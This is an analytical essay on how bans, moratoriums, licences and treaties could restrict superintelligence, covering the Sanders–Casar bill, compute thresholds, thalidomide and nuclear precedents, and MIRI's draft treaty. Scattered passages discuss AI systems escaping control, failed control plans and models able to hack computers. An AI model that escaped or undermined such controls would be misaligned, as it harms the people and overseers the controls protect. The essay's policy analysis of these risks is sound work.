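By then Ball and Tegmark were closer than the debate's title suggests. In The Cognitive Revolution's transcript, Ball says that if Tegmark could turn his concerns into a test with an acceptable threshold, and enough credible people backed it, the laboratories would probably run it without a law. He objects to requiring "some group of people to say affirmatively" that a company may proceed. This fits his broader view, which he gave to the podcaster Robert Wiblin, that government in a democratic society is "sort of meant to be reactive". Tegmark accepts a reactive approach for cars, which killed people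 before anyone required seat belts, but not for hydrogen bombs, where one mistake is too many. So they disagree less about licences in general than about whether superintelligence should be treated like cars or like hydrogen bombs.

The debate also helps to explain an earlier remark by Ball that surprised Daniel Kokotajlo. Ball said that "we shouldn't do this ever" would have bothered him less than "until proven safe". The second phrase requires somebody to gather evidence and somebody to judge it, whereas the first only expresses a moral judgement. Ball also wrote that he did not understand how existing research could proceed in the meantime.

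### Drugs and reactors as models

Tegmark's main example was thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for nausea. More than 10,000 children in 46 countries were born with deformities, but investigators identified only 17 in the United States, where the FDA had not approved the drug. Tegmark wrongly said that it caused over 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs.

The correct history supports Tegmark's case for requiring approval better than his own version does. Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, and the application went to Frances Kelsey, a newly hired pharmacologist who had reviewed only one application before. Her supervisors had expected a sleeping pill to be easy to review, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). She refused to approve the drug without further studies. The company's evidence "looked more like testimonials rather than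 scientific evidence", the FDA historian John Swann told The World (2013). Merrell withdrew the application in 1962, after doctors in Europe had connected the drug with birth defects.

Kelsey was at first concerned about nerve damage and how little the company knew about the drug's behaviour in the body, not about birth defects. The burden of proof therefore protected Americans from a harm that the regulator had not thought of, which is what Tegmark wants from an FDA for AI. A law against medicines that damage limbs would have had no effect on this drug until someone discovered that it damaged them.

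However, Kelsey worked under a weaker rule than the one Tegmark describes. It was a waiting period, and a company could sell its drug if the FDA did not reject the application within 60 days. Kelsey kept thalidomide off the market only by repeatedly finding the application inadequate, which restarted the 60 days each time. A less stubborn official might have let it through by doing nothing. After the scandal, Congress required the FDA's express approval before a drug could be sold, and required evidence that the drug works as well as evidence that it is safe.

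Tegmark said that before a company may start building a nuclear reactor, it must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does use that figure, but as a benchmark for serious damage to a reactor's core, not as a statutory condition. Licences depend on detailed engineering rules and a finding that the public has adequate protection, so reactor law is closer to Ball's description of aviation than to Tegmark's single target.

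The benchmark also allows for some accidents. The United States has about 94 working reactors, so if each just met the benchmark, the country could expect one damaged core about every 106 years. A country can survive such an accident, and engineers can estimate its likelihood because they know how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody has similar records for AI systems that escape control. Tegmark attempted a calculation with three students at MIT. By his account, the most popular plan for controlling superintelligence failed 92% of the time in their most optimistic scenario, a failure rate that would rule out a permit for a reactor.

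Reactors are still a better model than drugs in one respect, because a reactor needs a permit before construction. A company may make a new drug in its laboratory without the FDA's approval, since the drug harms nobody until someone takes it. If a superintelligence could be dangerous before its release, developers would also have to get approval before building it.

### Whether a licence that nobody can get is a ban

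Tegmark's remark that nobody could make a safety case yet leads to an argument that the dispute over labels is empty.

1. Prior approval forbids an activity by default.
2. A developer can get approval only by showing that its system meets the standard.
3. Nobody can now show that a superintelligence would meet any serious standard of safety.
4. So a rule of prior approval would now stop everyone from building superintelligence, just as a ban would.

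The first two premises follow from what prior approval means. People who agree on little else support the third. Hubinger is one, and *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion, argues that no technical solution for control is in sight and calls for a prohibition for that reason. The conclusion also depends on the regulator refusing weak evidence.

Even so, the conclusion holds at first. A politician who supports strict prior approval for superintelligence but tells voters that nobody wants to stop its development is misleading them. Campaigners who ask for a ban but say they would settle for a licence are conceding less than they seem to, at least at first.

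But the conclusion contains the word "now", and the rules differ in what happens later.

| | Today | One company shows that its system meets the standard | Most scientists agree that it is safe, but the public is opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Nobody may build | Nobody may build | Nobody may build |
| The Statement | Nobody may build | Nobody may build, unless scientists and the public are also convinced | Nobody may build |
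| Prior approval | Nobody may build | That company may build | Any company that meets the standard may build |

German administrative law has separate categories for these cases. The first is a *Verbot mit Erlaubnisvorbehalt*, a prohibition that reserves permission, which Schreiber examines in a study of environmental permits, *Das Regelungsmodell der Genehmigung im integrierten Umweltschutz*. The state does not object to the activity itself but wants to check each case beforehand. Building a house is the textbook example. Nobody may start without a permit, but an applicant who meets the formal and substantive requirements has a right to one (Kment, *Zulässigkeit von Vorhaben im Baurecht*). In *Eine Säule der Gesellschaft*, an exercise for law students, Grigoleit and Klanten (2024) apply a building code under which the authority must grant the permit if no rule of public law stands in the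 way. It cannot refuse just because the neighbours dislike the plans. If it fails to answer, the applicant can usually go to court after three months.

In the other category, the state regards the activity as harmful in general and allows only rare exemptions. German narcotics law treats heroin this way. The federal drug authority may permit someone to handle it only in exceptional cases, for scientific or other purposes in the public interest. A scientist can apply, but having a secure laboratory does not entitle them to an exemption.

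Tegmark's FDA for AI would work like a building-permit system. The Statement is much closer to the rule on heroin, but without its exemptions. If a company solved the problem of control, a building-permit rule would let it demand a decision, and a regulator that refused a permit would have to give reasons that a court could examine. Under the Statement, the company could only publish its results and hope to persuade scientists and voters.

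Both categories keep an activity illegal while its safety is unclear. In 2013 Germany's Federal Administrative Court decided nine cases about private sports betting, which needed a permit. According to Landesanwaltschaft Bayern (2013), the office that brought the appeals for Bavaria, the court held that officials could stop a business while it was unclear whether the business could qualify, and that this would have been disproportionate only if the business had obviously qualified. The ruling gives the equivalence argument limited support, because the right to a permit does not help an applicant who cannot yet show that it meets the standard.

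A licence is useful only if the applicant knows the standard in advance. Tegmark estimated that leading AI companies spend perhaps 1% of their budgets on safety, and said that drug companies spend far more on trials because the first to pass makes a lot of money. That incentive depends on having a test that companies can prepare for. "Show that you can control it" may be too vague, in which case a licence would give developers little more guidance than the Statement does.

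The rules also differ in scope, and the licence can be the stricter one: an FDA for AI could stop models that the Statement would not prohibit. To enforce a prohibition on superintelligence, the government would normally have to prove that a model was superintelligent, so the developer would benefit from any doubt about that. If every frontier model needed approval, a model could be refused because its safety was in doubt, whether or not it counted as superintelligence.

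Under the US Consumer Product Safety Act, the Consumer Product Safety Commission may ban a product if it presents an unreasonable risk of injury and "no feasible consumer product safety standard" would adequately protect the public, according to GovInfo. In 1988 the Commission banned lawn darts, a garden game with heavy pointed darts that had killed children. The Commission has to establish that no standard would work and then ban the product openly, rather than require a licence that nobody can obtain.

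Although the Act wasn't written for frontier AI, it is a useful model because it separates two claims that the third premise combines. The first is that a good standard exists but nobody can meet it yet, which is Tegmark's position and a reason for a licence. The second is that nobody can write a standard that would protect the public, which is close to Ball's point about proving a negative. Under the Act, Ball's point would be half of the case for a ban. The other half is an unreasonable risk, which Ball denies because he considers an AI takeover extremely unlikely. Someone who shares his doubts about standards but puts the chance of a takeover at 10% should probably prefer a ban to a licence.

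### Evidence about a system that nobody may build

This assumes that someone could eventually gather the evidence of safety. If Ball is right that researchers must build big parts of a superintelligence to test it, the Statement would prohibit the work needed to gather that evidence, and the ban could never be lifted.

Drug trials partly support Ball, because nobody discovered what thalidomide does to a foetus by reasoning about its chemistry. Tegmark's answer was to try an unfamiliar drug on a small number of mothers before going further. That works because a bad drug harms only the people who take it. But a superintelligence that escaped its test could harm everyone, so the last step, from a weaker system to a superintelligence, is not a small trial.

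Early nuclear physics suggests the opposite, since physicists learned a lot about reactors before they had one. Before Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor in Chicago in 1942, it built about 30 piles of graphite and uranium that were too small to sustain a chain reaction. The team used measurements of these piles to predict quite accurately how large a working reactor had to be.

It is not clear that AI researchers can do the same. Fermi had a theory that connected small piles with large ones, but the abilities of the next AI model often surprise even people who follow the field closely. Ball, for example, told Tegmark that he had opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 partly because he was not convinced that the next models would bring serious biological and cyber dangers. He changed his mind within months, when OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons step by step. Such surprises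 are a reason not to rely on weaker systems to show that a stronger one is safe, but they are also a reason not to build the stronger one to find out.

A research exemption could let scientists gather evidence while the prohibition lasts, but a badly drawn one can defeat the prohibition, as happened with thalidomide in the United States. The law of 1938 allowed companies to distribute new drugs for testing without specifying in detail how officials should oversee the tests, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Woman Who Stood Between America and a Generation of 'Thalidomide Babies'*. *Orphans in the Market* recounts that a company could send such drugs freely to qualified investigators as long as it labelled them as investigational. While Kelsey was holding up the application to sell thalidomide, Merrell gave more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who passed them on to about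 20,000 patients, at least 207 of whom were pregnant.

An exemption for AI "research" would be at least as easy to stretch. OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview when releasing it to the public in November 2022, and a company could describe almost any internal use of a model as an experiment. Drafters would do better to limit what researchers may build than to ask why they are building it. They could cap training compute or capability, so that scientists study systems well short of superintelligence. They could also require approval for each experiment, as Congress did in effect for drug trials in 1962. A third option is to confine the work to a few approved laboratories. This would be the easiest to monitor, but it would come closest to the monopoly that Ball fears.

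Each of these would make the Statement a different kind of rule. With a cap, it would still prohibit superintelligence but leave everything below the cap legal. With approved experiments or laboratories, it would resemble the German rule on heroin, in that companies that want a product would face a ban while a few scientists could get a licence. A cap is enough if researchers can tell from weaker systems whether a stronger one would be safe. If they cannot, lawmakers would have to either let someone build large parts of a superintelligence under guard or accept a prohibition that in practice never ends.

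## What each rule would oblige an AI company to do

Most proposals rely mainly on one kind of rule, but Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026 contains all three. It would ban superintelligence permanently, pause other advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is ready, and then require companies to get the department's approval.

Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on September 23, 2026, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later. Both are still in committee and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor, wants Democrats to take up a pause and a ban on their first day. President Trump could veto any such bill. According to Reason, Casar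 has spoken of a "skinny bill" limited to recursive self-improvement, so the next version may be much narrower.

### The ban, the pause and the charter

Under the permanent ban, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a superintelligence, and deployment includes internal use. The ban would therefore cover investors and anyone who keeps a copy of the weights, as well as the engineers who build the system. A company that produced a superintelligence by accident could not store it for later study.

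The same prohibition applies to any system with even one of the six precursor characteristics, which the bill defines as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. In November the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in its own research. Reason does not settle whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating, but it bases its claim that the bill outlaws existing models partly on the word "automate".

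Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says the Act would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. The bill's structure gives this reading some support. The pause leaves released models on the market, which would be pointless if the ban had already removed nearly all of them, and courts try to avoid interpretations that leave part of a statute without effect. But a court can't ignore a plain definition, so if Congress wants current models to stay on sale, it should say so in the text.

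The pause would start at once and cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that during the pause companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or deploy any they had not yet released.

The pause ends once the department is fully staffed and has established the required safety rules. Companies control neither condition, however much progress they make in safety research. The pause could also end without any progress on safety, because no one has to determine that AI has become safer.

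"Fully staffed" is an unusual test, since few government departments fill every post, and filling the top one can take years. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the Senate did not confirm its first director until July 2013, because Republican senators wanted to weaken the bureau first. Under the Act, senators could prolong the pause by refusing to confirm a secretary, and a president could end it early by hiring quickly and issuing rules that require little. The Act could reduce both risks by naming the posts that must be filled and setting minimum contents for the rules.

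After the pause, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department, much as an American bank needs one before it can take deposits. Roll Call reports that the department's rules would also require a company to submit a plan before development and get final approval before public deployment. Together, these requirements are a strict form of prior approval. They would be stricter if the department could reject a plan rather than only read it, because a company that has already spent heavily on training will press hard for permission to release.

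The department could inspect powerful models and order a company to disconnect a dangerous one from the internet, modify it or disable it. Ongoing supervision matters because a model can turn out to be dangerous long after a regulator has approved it.

### Prison, dissolution and a ten-year exclusion

The most severe penalty for individuals, 20 years in prison, would apply to certain company decision-makers and to people who work for no company, according to Tom's Guide. Employees who do not make the decisions would instead be excluded from the AI industry for ten years, HK01 reports. An exclusion that long would end most careers.

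These penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. In American criminal law, someone is usually reckless if they know of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and disregard it. Suppose a company's researchers warn its chief executive that the next training run has a one in five chance of producing a superintelligence. The chief executive goes ahead, and the run produces one. A prosecutor would not have to show that anyone wanted that result. A chief executive who never asked the researchers about the risk would be harder to convict, which gives executives a reason not to ask. Compulsory risk assessments before training, of the kind Amodei proposes, would remove the excuse of not knowing.

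Sanders and Casar propose what they call the "corporate death penalty" for companies. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes this as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. The government could also seize intellectual property and other assets connected with the violation.

Dissolution could deter executives who might accept a fine as a cost of doing business. But officials may hesitate to dissolve a company with hundreds of millions of users, because doing so would cut off all of them and put thousands of uninvolved employees out of work. A department with only this penalty might therefore let small violations pass. The Act partly addresses this problem by also letting the department take away a company's authorisation or shut down a single system.

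### One company's four projects

Suppose a company has four projects planned when the Act takes effect. It wants to train a small model with 4 × 10^24 operations, about as many as DeepSeek-R1 took, a medium one with 3 × 10^25, and a large one with 2 × 10^26. It also wants to fine-tune a model it released last year, which was trained with 5 × 10^25 operations.

An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in practice. At that rate, 10,000 chips would finish the small run in 12 days and the medium run in 87. The large run would take 19 months, so the company would use 100,000 chips and finish in about two months.

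The table compares the Act's pause with two simpler laws. One bans only superintelligence. The other, like the Hawley–Blumenthal bill (S. 2938), requires government evaluation above 10^26 operations.

| Project | The Act's pause | Ban on superintelligence alone | Evaluation duty above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small run, 4 × 10^24 | Allowed | Allowed, unless it produces a superintelligence | Allowed, with no duty |
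| Medium run, 3 × 10^25 | Forbidden | Allowed, unless it produces a superintelligence | Allowed, with no duty |
| Large run, 2 × 10^26 | Forbidden | Allowed, unless it produces a superintelligence | Allowed; the company must join the testing programme before release |
| Fine-tuning the released model | Forbidden, but the old version can stay on sale | Allowed, unless it produces a superintelligence | Allowed, with no duty |

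The pause is the strictest of the three rules for this company because it forbids three of the four projects, although it is the only rule meant to be temporary. The ban on superintelligence forbids none of the projects in advance, and the company might finish all four without breaking it.

Under a ban that defines superintelligence by its abilities, a company would not know in advance whether a large training run was legal. A cautious company might train in stages, test the model after each one and stop if its abilities approached the legal definition. A less cautious one would start the run, reasoning that none of its earlier models was a superintelligence.

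The company could begin the large training run immediately under the evaluation duty, because S. 2938 restricts only deployment. The bill's text on congress.wiki defines deployment as giving access to a system outside the developer's custody, including by open-sourcing it, so the company could use its large model internally indefinitely. If the Act's pause uses the same broad meaning of "deploy" as its ban, a company would have to stop using an unreleased model above 10^25 on the first day of the pause, even for its own programming.

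The full Act could restrict even the small run, because its prohibition on precursor characteristics does not depend on training compute. If the small model could help someone design a biological weapon, the company could not keep it. The company would also have to track the model's total compute. After a run of 4 × 10^24, it could use almost 6 × 10^24 more on post-training before the model reached 10^25 and the pause applied. That is one and a half times the original run, which is ample by past standards but may soon not be, since developers now use far more compute for reinforcement learning than they used to.

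The pause would cover even the fine-tuning project, which might need less than a thousandth of the original training compute, because the threshold applies to the system, not the size of the change. If users found a way to make the released model give instructions for a weapon, the company would normally fine-tune it to refuse, but the pause would forbid that modification. The company could instead withdraw the model or perhaps put a stronger filter around it, though a filter may also count as modifying the "system". The Act would let the department order repairs, but the department might have almost no staff to do so in the first months. An exemption for changes that only reduce danger would solve this, provided that someone checked what the changes did.

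The same restriction could affect people who have never trained a large model. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024 with weights that anyone can download, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. If the pause applies to everyone, a university department that adapted a downloaded copy to answer questions about tax law would violate the pause.

The compute for the cancelled large run would be enough for 50 legal runs of 4 × 10^24 FLOP each. The company could use those runs to study safety or to look for more efficient training methods. More efficient methods would weaken the threshold, because companies could train more capable models without exceeding it.

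After the pause, the small run would still need no approval if the threshold had not changed. For the medium and large runs, the company would need a charter, a filed plan and, before release, the department's approval. The department's definition of a new version would determine whether each later round of fine-tuning needed fresh approval.

### How a fixed threshold drifts

A compute threshold measures how much computation goes into training a model, and the same amount of computation produces a more capable model every year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If so, a run of *C* operations *t* years from now will produce a model about as capable as one that would take *C* × 6^*t* operations with today's methods.

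| Years after the law sets 10^25 | What a run of 10^25 is worth in today's terms | Threshold needed to keep the original meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 6 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10^27 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

In the example, the small run would match the forbidden medium run after about 13 months and the forbidden large run after about 26. A run just below the threshold would match the large one after 20 months. If the department took two years to hire its staff and write its rules, the company could legally train the equivalent of its cancelled flagship before the pause ended.

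That is probably too fast, because the estimate comes from years when nobody restricted large runs. Researchers often need large runs to find out which new methods work at full scale, so the pause would also slow the efficiency gains that would make it less effective. Some methods may also help large models more than small ones. Even if efficiency improved only threefold a year, a run just below 10^25 would match today's large run in less than three years.

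The threshold of 10^26 operations in S. 2938 already corresponds to a more capable model than it did when Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the bill in September 2025. If the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a model that took 10^26 operations then would have taken about 1.2 × 10^25 by late November 2026. Anthropic's releases fit this pattern. Most of its 2026 models stayed below 10^26 operations, as Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, noted in December, so the bill's testing programme would not have covered them.

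Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of these models' training compute have usually been too high. An official who relied on them would therefore have put some models on the wrong side of a 10^26 threshold. To apply any compute threshold, the government needs the company's own training records and some way to check them, such as data from the company's chip or cloud computing suppliers.

The Act allows for drift by having the secretary adjust the threshold every year. At the sixfold rate, the secretary would have to divide the threshold by six each year to preserve its original meaning. After two years it would be lower than the roughly 3 × 10^23 operations that OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. If an hour on one chip costs $2, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, and a run at the lowered threshold about $390,000. Many universities and start-ups could afford that, and they would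 all need charters. Sacks's complaint about burdens on small developers would then be much more convincing than at 10^25.

So the secretary would have to choose between missing dangerous models and regulating many harmless ones. A threshold works better as a first filter, above which developers must report a run and test the model, than as the line between legal and criminal. A developer whose harmless model crossed the threshold would lose the model under the pause, but only some time on paperwork under a reporting rule.

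### Promises to halt

Some companies have already promised to stop under certain conditions. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, quotes three of these promises. Meta said in 2025 that it would "stop development", OpenAI that it would "halt further development", and Anthropic, in 2023, that it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". Each promise applied only if a model became too dangerous for the company's safeguards, and the company itself would judge whether that had happened.

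OpenAI and Anthropic have since loosened their promises. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it said it would announce the change publicly. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with a version that no longer committed it to pausing regardless of what competitors did. The new version described delaying development if the company believed it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

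Roll Call quotes Casar as saying that relying on commitments based on a company's own risk tolerance "is not how this works in any other industry". Companies can reasonably argue that a careful developer who stops alone only lets less careful ones catch up. But if every company acts on this argument, none of them stops. A statute avoids this problem, at least within one country, because it stops all the rivals together.

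Sen. Bernie Sanders's office complained on September 3 that none of the three companies had taken meaningful steps to keep its promise. In November, Anthropic announced a delay to its next pretraining run, which partly answers that complaint.

Under California's SB 53, a large developer's promise to halt gains some legal force if the developer includes it in its published framework. But the company can rewrite the framework before breaking the promise, or keep the promise in a separate policy. In the example, the company could therefore start all three training runs unless its own tests triggered the promise, and it would have some freedom to reinterpret both the tests and the promise.

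### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, is also voluntary. Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, so the companies have to choose auditors before knowing what the auditors will check.

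These commitments resemble a duty to follow certain procedures, but with no penalty for failing to do so. None of them would stop any of the four projects. The company could continue a training run even if an auditor found that it had ignored its own safety plan, though the finding would be embarrassing and might help a prosecutor in California.

The accord is consistent with the administration's other measures. In June Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary process for developers to share frontier models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The Standard reports that Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release. As written, these provisions let the federal government examine a new model only if the company agrees, and they don't let it refuse permission for release.

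### The restriction on Claude Fable

The US government has held back at least two models. Some reports called its restriction on Anthropic's Claude Fable in June 2026 a ban. Representative Ted Lieu described the action more precisely in a statement included in Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026). He said the Commerce Department had awkwardly resorted to an export law to keep Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable from the public for a time because they could hack into computers.

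By this account, the restriction was in effect a short moratorium on the release of particular models from one company. Anthropic could still train other models, and its rivals could still release theirs. A ban might have made no difference to a customer who wanted Fable that month, but it would have made the model worthless to Anthropic.

The government used export law to delay a release, without any law that sets a safety standard for AI models. Export law exists to keep sensitive goods and technology away from foreigners, usually by requiring a licence before a company sends them abroad. It was not written to decide whether a product is safe enough for Americans, but it can block a general release, presumably because a company that offers a model to everyone online cannot easily keep foreign users out. The lack of a safety law is a drawback for the company, because such a law would specify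 what the company had to show and how soon the government had to answer.

The administration rejects mandatory licensing, but if officials can delay a release when they are worried about a model, developers already need something like permission. The MONITOR Act could formalise this approach. Lieu used the case to argue for a House bill that would require companies to report incidents and prepare responses ranging from an initial slowdown to a complete shutdown.

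### Permanent and temporary prohibitions in American property law

An American company that lost a valuable project to one of these rules might demand compensation. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it, and the Supreme Court has sometimes applied this to rules that make property useless even though the owner keeps it.

In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the owner had paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots before the state prohibited permanent houses on them. The Supreme Court held that removing all economically beneficial use of land is a taking, unless the state's existing property or nuisance law already ruled out that use. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), two moratoriums had kept owners near Lake Tahoe from building for 32 months. The Court refused to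 treat this as an automatic taking, since the land would recover its value when the moratoriums ended. It said judges must weigh the circumstances of each case and suggested that they look closely at any moratorium longer than a year.

A government that wants to avoid paying compensation therefore has some reason to prefer a moratorium to a ban. But both cases concern land, and in *Lucas* the Court said that owners of other property should expect new rules, even ones that might make that property worthless, because states have traditionally had so much control over commerce. A ban on superintelligence would also leave a company with chips, buildings and existing models that it could still use or sell, so it would be hard to argue that they had lost all their value.

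The reasoning in *Tahoe-Sierra* also fits AI badly because a model can lose most of its value during a temporary ban, while a beach lot is much the same after 32 months. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, a rival could match a frontier model 32 months later with less than a hundredth of its training compute. A company that finished such a model just before a 32-month pause, and could not release it until the pause ended, would then have something almost worthless.

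## What each rule would oblige a state to do

A law in one country can't stop a company in another from training a model that the law forbids. To restrict frontier AI everywhere, governments would have to make commitments to one another. These commitments differ in how a state consents to them, who checks that it complies, how it can withdraw and what happens if it breaks them.

### Four kinds of commitment

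| | Political declaration | Parallel moratorium | Treaty ban | Common standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How does a state consent? | A leader or minister signs | It announces its own halt, usually if rivals halt too | It signs and ratifies | It writes the agreed standards into its own law |
| Who checks? | Usually nobody | Each state's intelligence services | Inspectors, if the treaty provides for them | National regulators, sometimes with outside audits |
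| How does it leave? | It stops complying | It resumes | It gives notice, often 3 to 12 months | It changes its law |
| What follows a breach? | Criticism | Rivals resume too | Sanctions, or other parties suspend the treaty | Loss of access to foreign markets |

A rule's name is weak evidence of how firmly a state has committed itself, because a ban can appear in a non-binding declaration and a moratorium can appear in a binding treaty.

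A treaty binds only the states that consent to it. For the United States, consent normally requires two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators can block it. A parallel moratorium is quicker because each government only has to announce its own halt. Governments can easily halt an activity they carry out themselves, such as nuclear testing. But private companies train frontier models, so an American president who promised China a pause would probably need a new statute to make the companies stop.

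In civil aviation, an international body sets common standards, and each country applies them through its own regulator. If American officials find that a foreign regulator falls short, airlines from that country can't add flights to the United States. Governments could similarly shut out AI models from countries with poor oversight. This would matter to a company that wants foreign customers, but not to a government that wants a powerful model for its own use.

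### Nuclear tests since 1958

On October 31, 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks on ending nuclear tests. The two Western powers stopped testing for a year, on condition that the Soviet Union did the same. The Soviet Union stopped after two more tests in early November. There was no treaty or inspection. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice first. France, which had not agreed to stop, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

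The Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded a bomb on September 1. It had evidently prepared in secret, because it carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion ever. The United States resumed testing two weeks after the first Soviet test.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbade tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It has no end date, though a party can leave on three months' notice. As Scher and colleagues note, it left out underground tests because they were hard to detect. The superpowers moved their testing underground and carried out most of their nuclear tests after signing. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did not stop the arms race. An AI treaty that covered only large training runs could similarly lead companies to shift their effort to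 work that inspectors can't detect.

A 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for a numerical limit on AI training. The treaty took 16 years to enter into force, largely because American officials doubted they could measure Soviet explosions accurately from a distance.

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions, but it cannot enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it. Nine ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Still, only North Korea openly tested between 2000 and 2025. The other nuclear powers in effect observed a parallel moratorium, helped by more than 300 monitoring stations that already operate under the treaty even though it is not in force.

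A moratorium can last for decades without a treaty, at least when states have little to gain by breaking it. By the 1990s the main nuclear powers had less need to test warheads because they had working designs and computers to simulate them. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, it still wanted new warheads. Governments that hope for large military and economic gains from better AI are closer to that Soviet position.

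### Whaling since 1982

The International Whaling Commission's moratorium on commercial whaling is now close to a ban for the states it binds. In 1982 the Commission voted to set commercial catch limits at zero from 1986. People call this a moratorium because the Commission promised to assess the effects by 1990 and consider new limits. But raising a limit takes three-quarters of the votes. In 1994 the Commission accepted a scientific method for calculating safe catches, yet the limits stayed at zero, partly because many members had come to oppose commercial whaling altogether.

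The International Whaling Commission's moratorium on commercial whaling doesn't bind every member, because a member that objects within 90 days is exempt from a new rule. Norway objected and has hunted commercially since 1993. Japan objected too, but withdrew its objection under American pressure and continued whaling under an exemption for research. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify as research. Japan left the Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

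The right to object or leave probably helped the whaling moratorium survive, since countries that wanted to hunt did not have to end it first. Whales can survive hunting by a few countries, but a treaty that lets states opt out is useless to someone who believes that a single superintelligence could kill everyone.

### MIRI's draft treaty, step by step

Scher and colleagues at MIRI hold that belief, so their November 2025 draft is strict. The United States and China would at first be the only members of an Executive Council, each with a veto. The draft starts with limits on training.

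| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 operations | Free |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors at the site both approve in writing, and only with methods on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 | Forbidden, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10^23 | Forbidden |

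The treaty therefore combines a prohibition with prior approval. An unauthorised run that breaks these limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its developer says it was for, so nobody has to prove the developer's intent.

Inspectors can't check training without knowing where it might take place, so each country would have to bring every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into declared, monitored facilities within 120 days. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, so a small unmonitored cluster would be little use for forbidden training. Owners would keep their chips and could continue to run existing models. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory, and countries outside the treaty would normally be unable to buy any.

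The draft also restricts research, because any fixed compute limit becomes less effective as training methods become more efficient. Scher and colleagues assume that this efficiency triples each year. Governments would have to control or forbid work on better training methods for general-purpose AI and on more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

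American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, few enough to keep track of. They admit that a small group working on a different approach to AI, using ordinary computers, would be much harder to find.

If one party suspects another of hiding a site, it can request a challenge inspection, and the host must admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the Executive Council must approve the inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as a model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. The draft partly compensates by protecting whistleblowers and by forbidding states to interfere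 with each other's satellites and similar surveillance.

A state that breaks the rules could face extra monitoring, sanctions or the loss of its chips. As a last resort, other parties could sabotage its data centres with cyberattacks or bomb them, and they could do the same to a country that never signed. The parties would agree not to treat such an attack as aggression, but a country outside the treaty would not have agreed to this. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence, but the UN Charter ties that right to an armed attack, and many governments would deny that a training run is one.

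A party could withdraw on 12 months' notice, as in many arms treaties, but during that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters. After it left, the other parties could still use force if it started building superintelligence.

The agreement's stated aim is to prevent the "premature" creation of superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues say the halt might last decades. They suggest lifting it once alignment research has succeeded for several years, experts agree that its methods work on superintelligence, and a globally monitored project can proceed carefully. Judged by its purpose, the agreement is a conditional moratorium.

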